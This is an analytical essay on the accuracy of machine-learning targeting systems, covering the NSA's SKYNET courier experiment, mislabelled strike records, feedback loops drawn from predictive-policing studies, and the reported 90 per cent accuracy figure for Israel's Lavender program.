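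### Phones already under surveillance

The researchers also ran the program on all 55 million phones. They could not check who owned the phones that scored highest, so they counted how many were already "tasked", the NSA's word for phones under surveillance. With the larger training set, 6 of the top 100 and 21 of the top 500 were tasked. A random selection of 100 phones would have included 0.13 tasked phones on average, so they reported a 46-fold improvement and concluded they were "on the right track".

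The result shows that SKYNET's scores were related to the NSA's existing suspicions, but not that those suspicions were correct or concerned couriers. The Intercept's account of the top hits mentions supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service, and a person identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The figures for random choice imply that the NSA was monitoring about one active phone in 780. If that proportion held across all 55 million, it was monitoring about 70,000 phones, far more than any plausible number of couriers.

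A program can pick out the same people that analysts already suspected because both rely on the same clue. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a second set of NSA slides on the same project, lists questions that analysts were trying to answer from the phone records, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month. Suppose that analysts had put people under surveillance because they made this journey, and that all of them were innocent. A program that scored the journey highly would rank those people near the top, and the test would count each of them as a success.

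The training data may have inflated the agreement too. The number of tasked phones in the top 500 rose from 5 to 21 after the researchers added phone numbers from NSA reports to the training data. People who appear in such reports are presumably more likely to be under surveillance. The researchers also did not state whether they had removed the training phones from the ranking before counting.

The 479 phones in the top 500 that were not tasked are just as hard to interpret. Some may have belonged to couriers the NSA had never noticed, whom the program was meant to find. The researchers described "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as a discovery. Others will have belonged to people who just travelled a lot. The test counts any unnoticed couriers as failures, so it can underestimate accuracy as well as overestimate it.

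### The bureau chief

In one slide's example, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group when The Intercept reached him. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received recordings from him for broadcast. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that by the NSA's standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect. The slides contained no evidence of membership, and the NSA declined to explain the label.

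Letters found in bin Laden's compound support Zaidan's account, though they don't prove it. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary, but to offer any suggestions only indirectly. He also worried that the United States might be tracking Zaidan to find the people he met. He seems to have regarded Zaidan as a journalist he could use rather than a member under his command.

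SKYNET may have been working as intended here. The researchers had used it to look for phones that behaved like couriers' phones, and a reporter who visits al-Qaeda's leaders may well make the same journeys as the people who carry their messages. His high score was a reasonable result of that search but poor evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda, because phone records can show where he went without showing why.

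Zaidan already had a number in the government's database of terrorism suspects, which suggests that an agency had opened a file on him before SKYNET ranked him. The researchers presented him as an example of what the program could find, but his score may only have matched an earlier mistake.

### Ball's criticism and the replies

Patrick Ball, research director of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the experiment in 2016. He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm but that the NSA had trained it on too few and unrepresentative examples and had not tested it adequately. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes his interview with Ars Technica, in which he said that if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training, the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit".

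The NSA avoided this mistake for the couriers by holding out each phone in turn, but it is less clear whether it also did so for the random phones. The researchers trained the forest on 100,000 of them as examples of ordinary people, and did not state whether they measured the false alarm rate on a different 100,000. A forest tends to give low scores to phones it was trained to classify as innocent, so if they used the same ones, the false alarm rate among the other 55 million would be higher than 0.18 or 0.008 per cent. A similar problem could have affected the couriers after the training data grew. If a held-out courier's number also appeared in one of the reports that mentioned couriers, the program might still have trained on it.

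Ball was also right that seven phones are too few, and holding them out one by one does not make them representative. The sample included only couriers the NSA had already found. If they worked together, their routines probably resembled one another, so each held-out courier was easy to find using the other six. A courier in a different network, or one who left his phone at home, might have been much harder to detect.

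Defenders could fairly reply that the work was preliminary, but that does not make the error rates any more reliable. The researchers wrote on their last slide that "much remains to be done", and that the number of tasked phones near the top was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in practice. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which quoted Ball's verdict that the work was "bad science", acknowledged that the NSA might since have refined or abandoned the program.

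Another reply is that nobody has shown that SKYNET chose drone targets. The Guardian writer Martin Robbins raised this doubt, and Just Security, which cited him, called it unlikely that the program selected targets by itself. An agency that finds a courier also has good reason to follow him to his leaders before anyone kills him. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, was speaking about phone data in general when he said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", a remark critics often quote. An analyst can use phone data to locate a known person without machine learning.

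Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET's analysis had put him on a list of people to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018 because the link between the program and such a list was "mere speculation presented as a fact". The judge noted that he had not named anyone flagged by SKYNET whom the United States had then attacked. She allowed a second journalist's claim to continue because he said he had narrowly survived five air attacks in Syria within three months. The court ruled on Zaidan's allegations before either side produced evidence, so it made no finding about how the NSA used SKYNET. But the defenders are right on the public record. The 4,400 and 99,000 false alarms are projections from an experiment, and it would be wrong to describe them as people the United States targeted.

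Analysts may have checked the program's results against other intelligence. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm probably had an advisory role and that he hoped human analysts made the final decisions. The second set of slides supports him, since it lists the courier models as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" who would evaluate the travel reports. Further checks can turn a low-precision list into a high-precision one, but only if they are independent enough of the program's reasons for flagging people.

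### When further intelligence helps

Suppose SKYNET has flagged 500 couriers and 4,400 other people, and analysts consult a second source. That source implicates 80 per cent of the flagged couriers, leaving 400 of them on the list. The precision of the shortened list depends on how many of the 4,400 others the source also implicates.

| Share of the flagged non-couriers whom the second source also implicates | Couriers left | Others left | Precision |
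|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 400 | 220 | 65 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 400 | 1,760 | 19 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 400 | 3,520 | 10 per cent |

The first row applies if the second source wrongly implicates 5 per cent of ordinary people and its errors are independent of SKYNET's. Adding another independent source of the same quality would leave 320 couriers and 11 others, a precision of 97 per cent. But the miss rate would also rise, with 680 of the original 1,000 couriers now missed.

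In the last row the second source adds nothing, because it responds to the same resemblance as SKYNET. It might wrongly implicate only 5 per cent of the general population, but SKYNET's list is made up of the people whose phone use most resembles that of couriers, and the source will implicate most of them again. To measure how much the source can correct SKYNET, an analyst has to test it on innocent people SKYNET has already flagged, because a test on the general population will give too high an estimate.

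Several of the follow-up steps on the NSA's slides had this weakness. The slides instruct analysts to look at a flagged phone's common routes and meeting places, its contacts, and signs that people were sharing handsets. Analysts are then supposed to repeat the procedure with any new phones they find and to "correlate with other known and suspected selectors". Some of these steps could reveal new facts, such as a regular meeting with a confirmed al-Qaeda member. But they used the same kind of phone records as the program, and contact with a *suspected* person is only as informative as the earlier suspicion.

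Intercepted communications can also give a misleading picture of someone's contacts. Experiments in 2008 on phone billing records and intercepted data revealed a "huge disparity between our view of the world and ground truth", according to a research handbook from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, quoted in emptywheel's *Data Mining Research Problem Book, Working Thread*. If intercepts capture a man's calls to a suspect but miss many of his calls to colleagues and customers, checking the intercepts will not clear him.

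Sources that share no data can also fail to be independent. In *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan told The Intercept that Syrian state television had also called him a member of al-Qaeda, after he reported from a rebel stronghold. An analyst could have counted the watch list, SKYNET and the Syrian broadcast as three sources that agreed. But all three accusations could have followed from his job. The watch-list entry may have rested on his meetings with al-Qaeda's leaders, SKYNET probably flagged him because of journeys he made for such work, and the Syrian government had its own reason to discredit him.

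Even an honest informant who knew nothing of the NSA might not have helped. If he had seen Zaidan enter a militant commander's house, his report would have been true and from a separate source, but it would not have shown whether Zaidan was a journalist or a courier, because both visit commanders. For this purpose, two sources are independent only if their mistakes about innocent people are unrelated, and here Zaidan's work as a journalist would have made him look suspicious to both.

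For the same reason, searching a smaller population with a higher base rate may not improve precision. Suppose that one million of the 55 million phones regularly travel the routes that couriers use, including the phones of all 1,000 couriers. The base rate in this group is 55 times higher than in the whole country. But if SKYNET flagged people because of their travel, all 4,400 false alarms will also be in the group. The false alarm rate within it is then 0.44 per cent, also 55 times higher, and precision remains 10 per cent. The NSA's first detector showed a similar effect when it did much worse against a more relevant comparison group. Narrowing the search would help if analysts relied on information that SKYNET had not used, such as a captured list of couriers' names.

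A human team planning a signature strike starts with a much smaller population than SKYNET did, perhaps the visitors to one compound, and the share of fighters among them may be far higher than one in 55,000. SKYNET's low precision therefore does not show that drone strikes are equally imprecise. Dependent evidence is still a problem for drone strikes, since the eight hours of observations in Kabul all rested on one initial suspicion about the white Corolla.

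The most useful second source is often one that could reveal an innocent explanation for the suspicious behaviour. Just Security warned that the United States devoted far more resources to identifying targets than to verifying that people were civilians. In Zaidan's case the NSA did not need another source, because his employer's name was on the same slide as the statement that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

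## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on examples that people have labelled. They adjust the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, then usually test it on more examples from the same source. If officials recorded dead civilians as fighters, the model learns to make the same error, and the test counts those errors as correct answers.

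Suppose strikes have killed 1,000 men, 600 of them fighters and 400 civilians. Officials clear 40 of the civilians and record the other 360 as fighters, so the record lists 960 fighters and 40 civilians. A model that reproduces the record exactly scores 100 per cent against it. But only 600 of the 960 men it flags were fighters, so its true precision is 62.5 per cent. The table compares it with two other models.

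| Model | Agreement with the record | True precision | True false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the record | 100 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Flags everyone | 96 per cent | 60 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Flags exactly the 600 fighters | 64 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |

The model that makes no mistakes gets the lowest score, because the 360 civilians mislabelled as fighters count as fighters the model missed. Engineers who relied on the score would prefer a program that flags everyone.

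### Which errors a model can tolerate

*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) sorts label errors by what they depend on. Random errors affect every label with the same probability, as when a clerk sometimes presses the wrong key. Class-dependent errors are more common for one class than the other, as when officials record unidentified men as fighters by default. Feature-dependent errors also vary with the person's circumstances. For example, officials might clear a shopkeeper in the capital more readily than a herder in a remote valley.

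One equation covers all three. Among people with features *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a person really is a fighter and *r*(*x*) the probability that the record lists the person as one. Officials record a share *u*(*x*) of the fighters as civilians and a share *c*(*x*) of the civilians as fighters. Then, as Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show:

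*r*(*x*) = [1 − *u*(*x*)] *t*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) [1 − *t*(*x*)]

The first term covers fighters whom officials labelled correctly, and the second covers civilians they labelled as fighters. A model trained on the record estimates *r*, but its users want to know *t*.

Random errors do the least harm. If officials mislabel 20 per cent of each class, someone whose probability of being a fighter is *t* has a probability *r* = 0.2 + 0.6*t* of being labelled one. Because *r* is above 0.5 exactly when *t* is, an ideal model with a 50 per cent threshold flags the same people as it would with perfect labels, though it needs more examples to learn from. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proved that this holds for two classes whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. The error rate can vary from person to person, provided that it is the same for fighters and civilians with the same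 features.

They also trained a simple classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using human labels of which 40 per cent were wrong. It still classified 95.7 per cent of the test photographs correctly. This is good evidence that poor labels need not ruin a model, but the correct label was probably still the most likely one for nearly all of the photographs. When officials record 90 per cent of dead civilians as fighters, the most likely label for a civilian is the wrong one.

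Engineers can correct class-dependent errors if they know the error rates. Suppose officials had chosen the 40 cleared civilians by lot. Then *u* = 0, *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.9 + 0.1*t*. Even a man who is certainly a civilian has an *r* of 0.9, so a model with a 50 per cent threshold flags everyone. But it still ranks people in the right order, and an engineer can recover the true probability:

*t* = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *u* − *c*)

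A man with an *r* of 0.95 therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter. The correction requires *u* + *c* to be less than 1. Recent work such as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) still relies on this condition. If officials also recorded one fighter in ten as a civilian, the sum would be 1. The record would then list 90 per cent of both groups as fighters, so it would contain no information about whether a given man was a fighter or a civilian.

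The correction is also very sensitive to mistakes in *c*. If officials had mislabelled 94 per cent of civilians, the same man would have a 17 per cent chance of being a fighter. Errors in *r* matter too. The engineer divides by 0.1, so a three-point error in the model's estimate becomes a 30-point error in the answer.

An investigator could estimate *c* using what Im and Grigas call anchor points, cases whose true class is certain. This would mean taking a group of dead people who were definitely civilians and counting how many the record lists as fighters. Young children clearly qualify, but officials recognise them as civilians much more easily than they do civilian men. If officials mislabelled only 30 per cent of dead children and the engineer used that rate for everyone, the engineer would calculate a 93 per cent chance that the man with an *r* of 0.95 was a fighter.

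Feature-dependent errors are harder still, because nobody can tell from the record alone how common they are. Suppose it lists 95 per cent of the men killed in one district as fighters. Perhaps half of them were fighters and officials mislabelled 90 per cent of the civilians, or perhaps 95 per cent were fighters and officials made no mistakes. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and more records made the same way would not help anyone choose between them. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) makes the general point that nobody can identify such error rates without adding constraints.

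Im and Grigas proved that in that case some error remains however many examples the engineer collects, unless the engineer also has correctly labelled examples or makes strong assumptions about the data. Zhu and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss", found that in the worst case hardly any method does better than ignoring the label errors. This is bad news for anyone whose labels are wrong about a whole group of people.

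### Learning who can be cleared

A model can reproduce the example's labels on new cases only if some feature separates the 40 cleared civilians from the other 360. No such feature would exist if officials had cleared people at random. But if they clear a dead civilian only when he had identity papers, his death made the news or he had influential relatives, the rule "flag everyone except men with these advantages" fits the record perfectly, provided that none of the fighters had them. A model that learns this rule identifies the men who can be cleared rather than all the civilians.

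The difference is obvious when the model is applied to a new population. In the invented valley of 100 men, 20 are fighters and 80 are civilians. If 8 of the civilians have these advantages, the model flags the other 92 men, and its precision is 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for picking men at random. The model's true precision among the dead was 62.5 per cent almost entirely because so many of them were fighters.

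A model choosing targets could use features that tend to go with press coverage, such as living in a capital city or working for a foreign organisation, even though it could not use the coverage itself, which appears only after a death. The US military admitted within three weeks that Zemari Ahmadi, the aid worker killed in Kabul, was not a bomber, but took more than seven years to acknowledge the "teenage male" killed near El Buur in rural Somalia. A model trained on many such records could learn to associate remote districts with fighters partly because nobody had investigated the deaths there.

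Training several models and comparing their answers would not reliably expose errors learned from wrong labels, because two models that agree about a suspect may share the same error. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 13 methods to train models on photographs that people had labelled with about 82 per cent accuracy. Against correct labels, the models scored between 84.5 and 90 per cent, so they had avoided some of the labellers' mistakes. But they tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they had learned from different people's labels.

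### Confirmed fighters and everyone else

An agency may have a short list of confirmed fighters and no information about anyone else. The simplest approach is to treat everyone else as innocent, as the NSA did with its random phones in the SKYNET experiment. A more careful approach, called learning from positive and unlabelled data, is to treat everyone else as a mixture of civilians and undiscovered fighters.

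Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 men are fighters, and the agency has confirmed 20 of them. The simple approach labels the other 980 men as innocent, including 80 fighters. In the equation, *u* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, so *r* = 0.2*t*. A man who is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter has an 18 per cent chance of being on the confirmed list, and a model with a 50 per cent threshold flags nobody. If the agency was equally likely to confirm any fighter, engineers can divide *r* by 0.2 to recover the true probability.

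Labels that count only confirmed fighters as fighters make a good model look bad. If a model flags all 100 fighters and 10 civilians, its true precision is 91 per cent. But if only 20 of those fighters are confirmed, a tester using these labels will report 18 per cent. Labelling the dead as fighters by default makes a bad model look good.

Engineers can divide by 0.2 only if they know that the agency has found a fifth of the fighters, which requires knowing how many fighters there are. Statisticians call this kind of problem mixture proportion estimation, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) treats it as closely related to estimating label error rates.

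The confirmed fighters also have to be typical of the rest. An agency is more likely to confirm men who use phones or have been seen by an informant. A model trained on those men will find others like them and give low scores to fighters who live differently, and dividing every score by the same number will not fix that.

The number of fighters hidden among the "innocent" examples depends on where those examples come from. Hardly any of SKYNET's random phones would have belonged to couriers, because couriers were rare. In the valley, one-fifth of the men randomly sampled as innocent examples would be fighters. So an agency that narrows its search to places with more fighters also mislabels more of them as innocent.

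### When the records confirm the signature

Wrong labels can also affect who gets attacked next. Analysts choose targets who match a signature, and officials record most of the dead as fighters, so the record appears to show that people who match the signature are nearly always fighters. Analysts then trust the signature more, and engineers who retrain a model on the record teach it to score the same pattern highly.

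It is not publicly known whether any military has retrained a targeting model on such records. The closest research concerns predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to send patrols based on records of past crimes. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied an algorithm published by the company PredPol to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols to those same areas. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, the algorithm's confidence in its choices rose steadily. They concluded that the algorithm was predicting where police would patrol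 rather than where crimes would occur.

The police data in Oakland were biased from the start, but a feedback loop can also develop from representative data. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that such data become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn holding balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, a second ball of the same colour goes in. If visits find a crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they add balls for areas that no officer visited, but the area with more crime still gets more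 than its share of patrols.

The same urn can represent a choice between two signatures. Suppose 30 per cent of the people matching signature A are fighters, and 60 per cent of those matching signature B. Early records list 90 fighters killed under A and 10 under B, and analysts choose each signature in proportion to the fighters recorded under it. If the labels are accurate, B will draw level when the combined record reaches about 1,600 fighters. If officials record 90 per cent of dead civilians as fighters, A will appear right 93 per cent of the time and B 96 per cent. B would then need more than 10³¹ recorded deaths to draw level, far more people than have ever lived.

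In this respect the loop could be worse for strikes than for policing. An officer who finds no crime adds nothing to the record, so visits to a quiet area do little to make the algorithm send more patrols there. But when the default label for the dead is "fighter", almost every death counts as a success. The strike equivalent of residents' reports is also weaker, because the military often rejects what families and journalists tell it about the dead.

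Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding more of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. In their simulations, this brought the algorithm back to roughly the right split of patrols. They acknowledged that it might fail if the recorded crimes did not reflect the true rates. The method corrects only for how often officers look, so it would not correct false labels on the people killed.

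There is also evidence that predictive policing need not make bias worse. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm drew up officers' patrol maps on some days and human analysts did so on others. Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. But the trial did not test whether the analysts' own choices were biased, and the algorithm used data on burglaries and car thefts, which the public had mostly reported. Brantingham and colleagues warned that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems that learn from arrests. Strike records are more like arrest records than reports from the public, because the attackers themselves create them.

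The newest study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. PredPol's method was generally more accurate and less biased than a simple map of recent crimes, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the feedback loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland, so it is harder to predict which way a loop will go. The simple map also produced a loop, so human analysts who rely on old strike records could probably create one without any machine learning.

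The policing studies make the feedback mechanism credible, but their numbers do not apply to drone strikes. A city records thousands of crimes a year, while a drone campaign may carry out only a few dozen strikes. Commanders may also change a signature for other reasons before a feedback loop has had much effect.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Researchers can measure label errors directly in the public data sets they use to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each one, or a sample of them for the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figure was about 6 per cent, and a closer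 review by experts suggested it was nearer 20.

These errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models on ImageNet, but on the mislabelled photographs alone the ranking almost reversed. When the researchers corrected the labels, the model that had agreed best with the wrong ones fell from first place to 29th, and the model in last place rose to first. Larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. If the share of mislabelled photographs rose from about 3 to 9 per cent, a small model would overtake a larger one that had seemed better. In the example of the 1,000 dead men, 36 per cent of the labels are wrong.

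In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four data sets used to test software that finds objects in pictures. Most of the errors they found were unlabelled objects. The new labels changed the models' scores considerably but left their rankings largely stable, which agrees with the earlier finding.

The exception was KITTI, a set of street scenes in which the researchers labelled 60 per cent more objects. The score of one model trained on the original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while a general-purpose model rose from fourth place to first. Part of the change came from areas that KITTI's creators had deliberately left unlabelled. But the specialised models had probably also learned to ignore the objects that the original labellers ignored, which raised their scores on the original test.

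Software is not yet good at finding wrong labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that methods which work well on artificial errors do poorly on real ones. The best method on KITTI found 62 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its warnings were false. People then have to check each warning. With a photograph they can do this by looking at the object again, but a reviewer who looks again at drone footage of a dead man usually still can't see whether he was a fighter.

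Human reviewers also tend to accept the label they are shown. In one of the data sets, people were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose a label for a kitchen object when the researchers had suggested it. The effect was weak or absent for street scenes, so it seems to depend on how ambiguous the picture is. Analysts reviewing a model's suggestion that an unknown man is a fighter have to judge far more ambiguous evidence.

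## What did Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy measure?

About two weeks into the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had flagged as militants, and judged that 90 per cent had been correctly identified. The army then let officers act on the program's output without examining the evidence behind it, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Unlike SKYNET's error rates, which came from an experiment, this figure was reportedly used to justify real strikes. The army disputes the officers' account.

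Lavender listed people by name, so strikes on its targets do not quite fit the definition of a signature strike. But it listed them because their data resembled those of known militants, which is the same kind of classification analysts make when they judge a stranger by his behaviour.

### The system the officers described

The officers said that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features known members shared and looked for those features in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200 gives examples of features for a similar machine, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

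Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, identified Lavender's method as learning from positive and unlabelled data. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), he said that the program compares everyone with a few confirmed militants and scores them by their similarity. If he is right, a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. But Rehak relied on the published journalism, so his description is not independent evidence of how Lavender works.

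Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. The number of targets rose and fell as they moved the threshold. Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of the four, a senior officer called B., described that figure as the peak. The army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and its list of them contained a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it reportedly decided to target every member of the armed wings this way, including junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

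A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A program that learns from a rescue worker's calls will give higher scores to other civilians who make similar calls.

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each flagged person, mainly to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. The armed wings have no women, so officers treated a flagged woman as a mistake. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 100 officers, working ten hours a day, 37 days. Another source argued that in war there is no time to check junior militants that carefully. But Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the investigation, said in The New Yorker's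 *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024) that some lower-ranking officers found the rule outrageous and checked more than it required.

Abraham said all six of his sources had been drafted after 7 October, served in the intelligence directorate and had used programs like Lavender themselves. Most were critical of what they had been asked to do, though B. trusted the program more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The 20-second figure and the account of the civil defence workers each come from one source, so they have less support than some other details.

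### The army's answer

The Israeli army (IDF) replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In the version The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army also called some of the claims "baseless in fact", without specifying which.

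The directives and the officers' account can both be true, because the officers described what people did in practice. The denial of predictive AI is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He said they had used it in Gaza in May 2021, with people making the final decisions.

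The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they based it on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, whose identities they concealed. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), the army objected that nobody could independently verify the service and role of an interviewee who made one of the most serious claims.

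On the same day, security officials acknowledged to the reporter Elisha Ben Kimon, for his Hebrew article on the technology behind the *NAZA* controversy (2026), that various algorithms had been used for "incrimination", the army's term for establishing that someone is a legitimate target. They added that at least two people had to approve the target before any strike, first an intelligence officer and then a commander in the operations branch. In 2024 the army had told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate anyone and that its tools merely assisted officers. The unnamed officials spoke of algorithms, which need not mean AI, but their account is closer to that of the six sources than the army's 2024 statement was.

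The army followed with a formal statement on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026) lists its seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The army called Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and insisted that AI "has never independently selected targets". The second claim would be true even if officers had accepted each name after 20 seconds, so the statement does not show how much checking took place. The army also complained that the interviewees had seen only the early, intelligence stages of the process. That is a fair objection to their accounts of how strikes were approved, but the accuracy check was itself intelligence work. None of the seven points gave a different figure for Lavender's accuracy.

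### Elliott and Cox on the two accounts

The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two sides in *Expedient or Reckless*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in April 2024. He proposed that the army was describing what its tools were designed to do, while the newspapers' sources were describing how officers used them after 7 October. On this reading, Lavender began as an aid to analysis and became a way to validate targets. He noted that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews.

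Elliott also looked for evidence of haste in the army's own announcements. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and thought it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that rate. But by his numbers, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target, which is short but far longer than 20 seconds. The total also doesn't separate people from buildings, and the 100 hours ended before the army reportedly approved relying on Lavender. The figures therefore provide very little information about Lavender, although they do show the pace of the bombing.

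Brian Cox, an academic and former US military lawyer, replied in the comments. He wrote that a lawyer need not see every file, because commanders learn to apply the law themselves, and that Elliott was wrong to want a firewall between intelligence and operations staff. In Cox's experience the two work best together, and separating them would increase the risk to civilians. More broadly, he objected that Elliott had accused an army of widespread crimes based on "conjecture, innuendo, and hearsay". He said nobody outside the newspapers could judge how much the unnamed sources knew or whether they were biased. He thought it just as reasonable to suppose that the army cared about the law and had used technology to improve its targeting.

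Elliott answered that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its air strikes are lawful, so outsiders may ask how thorough that review was. He defended keeping roles separate by pointing to an official Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, where operations staff had interfered in the work of intelligence analysts. As a former journalist, he trusted the newspapers to have vetted their sources, and he thought the army's statements corroborated many of their claims.

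The 90 per cent figure comes from the same anonymous testimony that Cox rightly says would be a poor basis for a conviction. Anyone who accepts the figure, even to defend Lavender, is relying on those sources and also has to consider what they said about how the army used the program.

### What the sample could show

Suppose that reviewers checked 300 flagged people and confirmed 270 of them. If they picked the 300 at random, the 95 per cent margin of error is

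1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. The share that reviewers would have confirmed if they had checked everyone on the list is then probably between 87 and 93 per cent. A sample of 10,000 would have narrowed the margin to 0.6 points. For most purposes 300 is enough, so the size of the sample is not the main weakness of the check.

The sample contained only people whom Lavender had flagged, so it could not show how many fighters the program had missed. Suppose 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list, or 33,300, were fighters. If the armed wings had 35,000 members, Lavender missed about 5 per cent of the members. If they had 50,000, it missed about a third. The check would have found 90 per cent accuracy in both cases.

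Precision of 90 per cent is at least plausible for Gaza. At that precision, the 3,700 people wrongly listed would be about 0.16 per cent of the territory's civilians, which is close to the false alarm rate of SKYNET's first random forest. But fighters were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people belonged to the armed wings, there were about 56 civilians for each member, whereas SKYNET was used to look for one courier among at least 55,000 phones.

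### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers could correct Lavender only if they had evidence that Lavender did not have. The officers did not describe what evidence the reviewers used, but software had probably already processed some of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the army collects too much raw data for people to clean by hand and that AI typically helps clean it.

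If the reviewers looked at the same calls and contacts as Lavender, they would have tended to find the same people suspicious. Suppose that only 210 of the 300 were fighters. The reviewers confirm all 210, but they also confirm 60 of the 90 civilians because those 60 have records that look like fighters' records. They would then have confirmed 270 of the 300 and would report 90 per cent accuracy, although the true precision was 70 per cent.

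Cautious reviewers may also have rejected real fighters for lack of evidence, because the army knew little about junior militants. The true precision would then have been above 90 per cent. Some of the people they rejected may have been women, whom officers would later have removed by listening to their voices. If 10 of the 30 rejected people were women, precision among the remaining men would have been 93 per cent.

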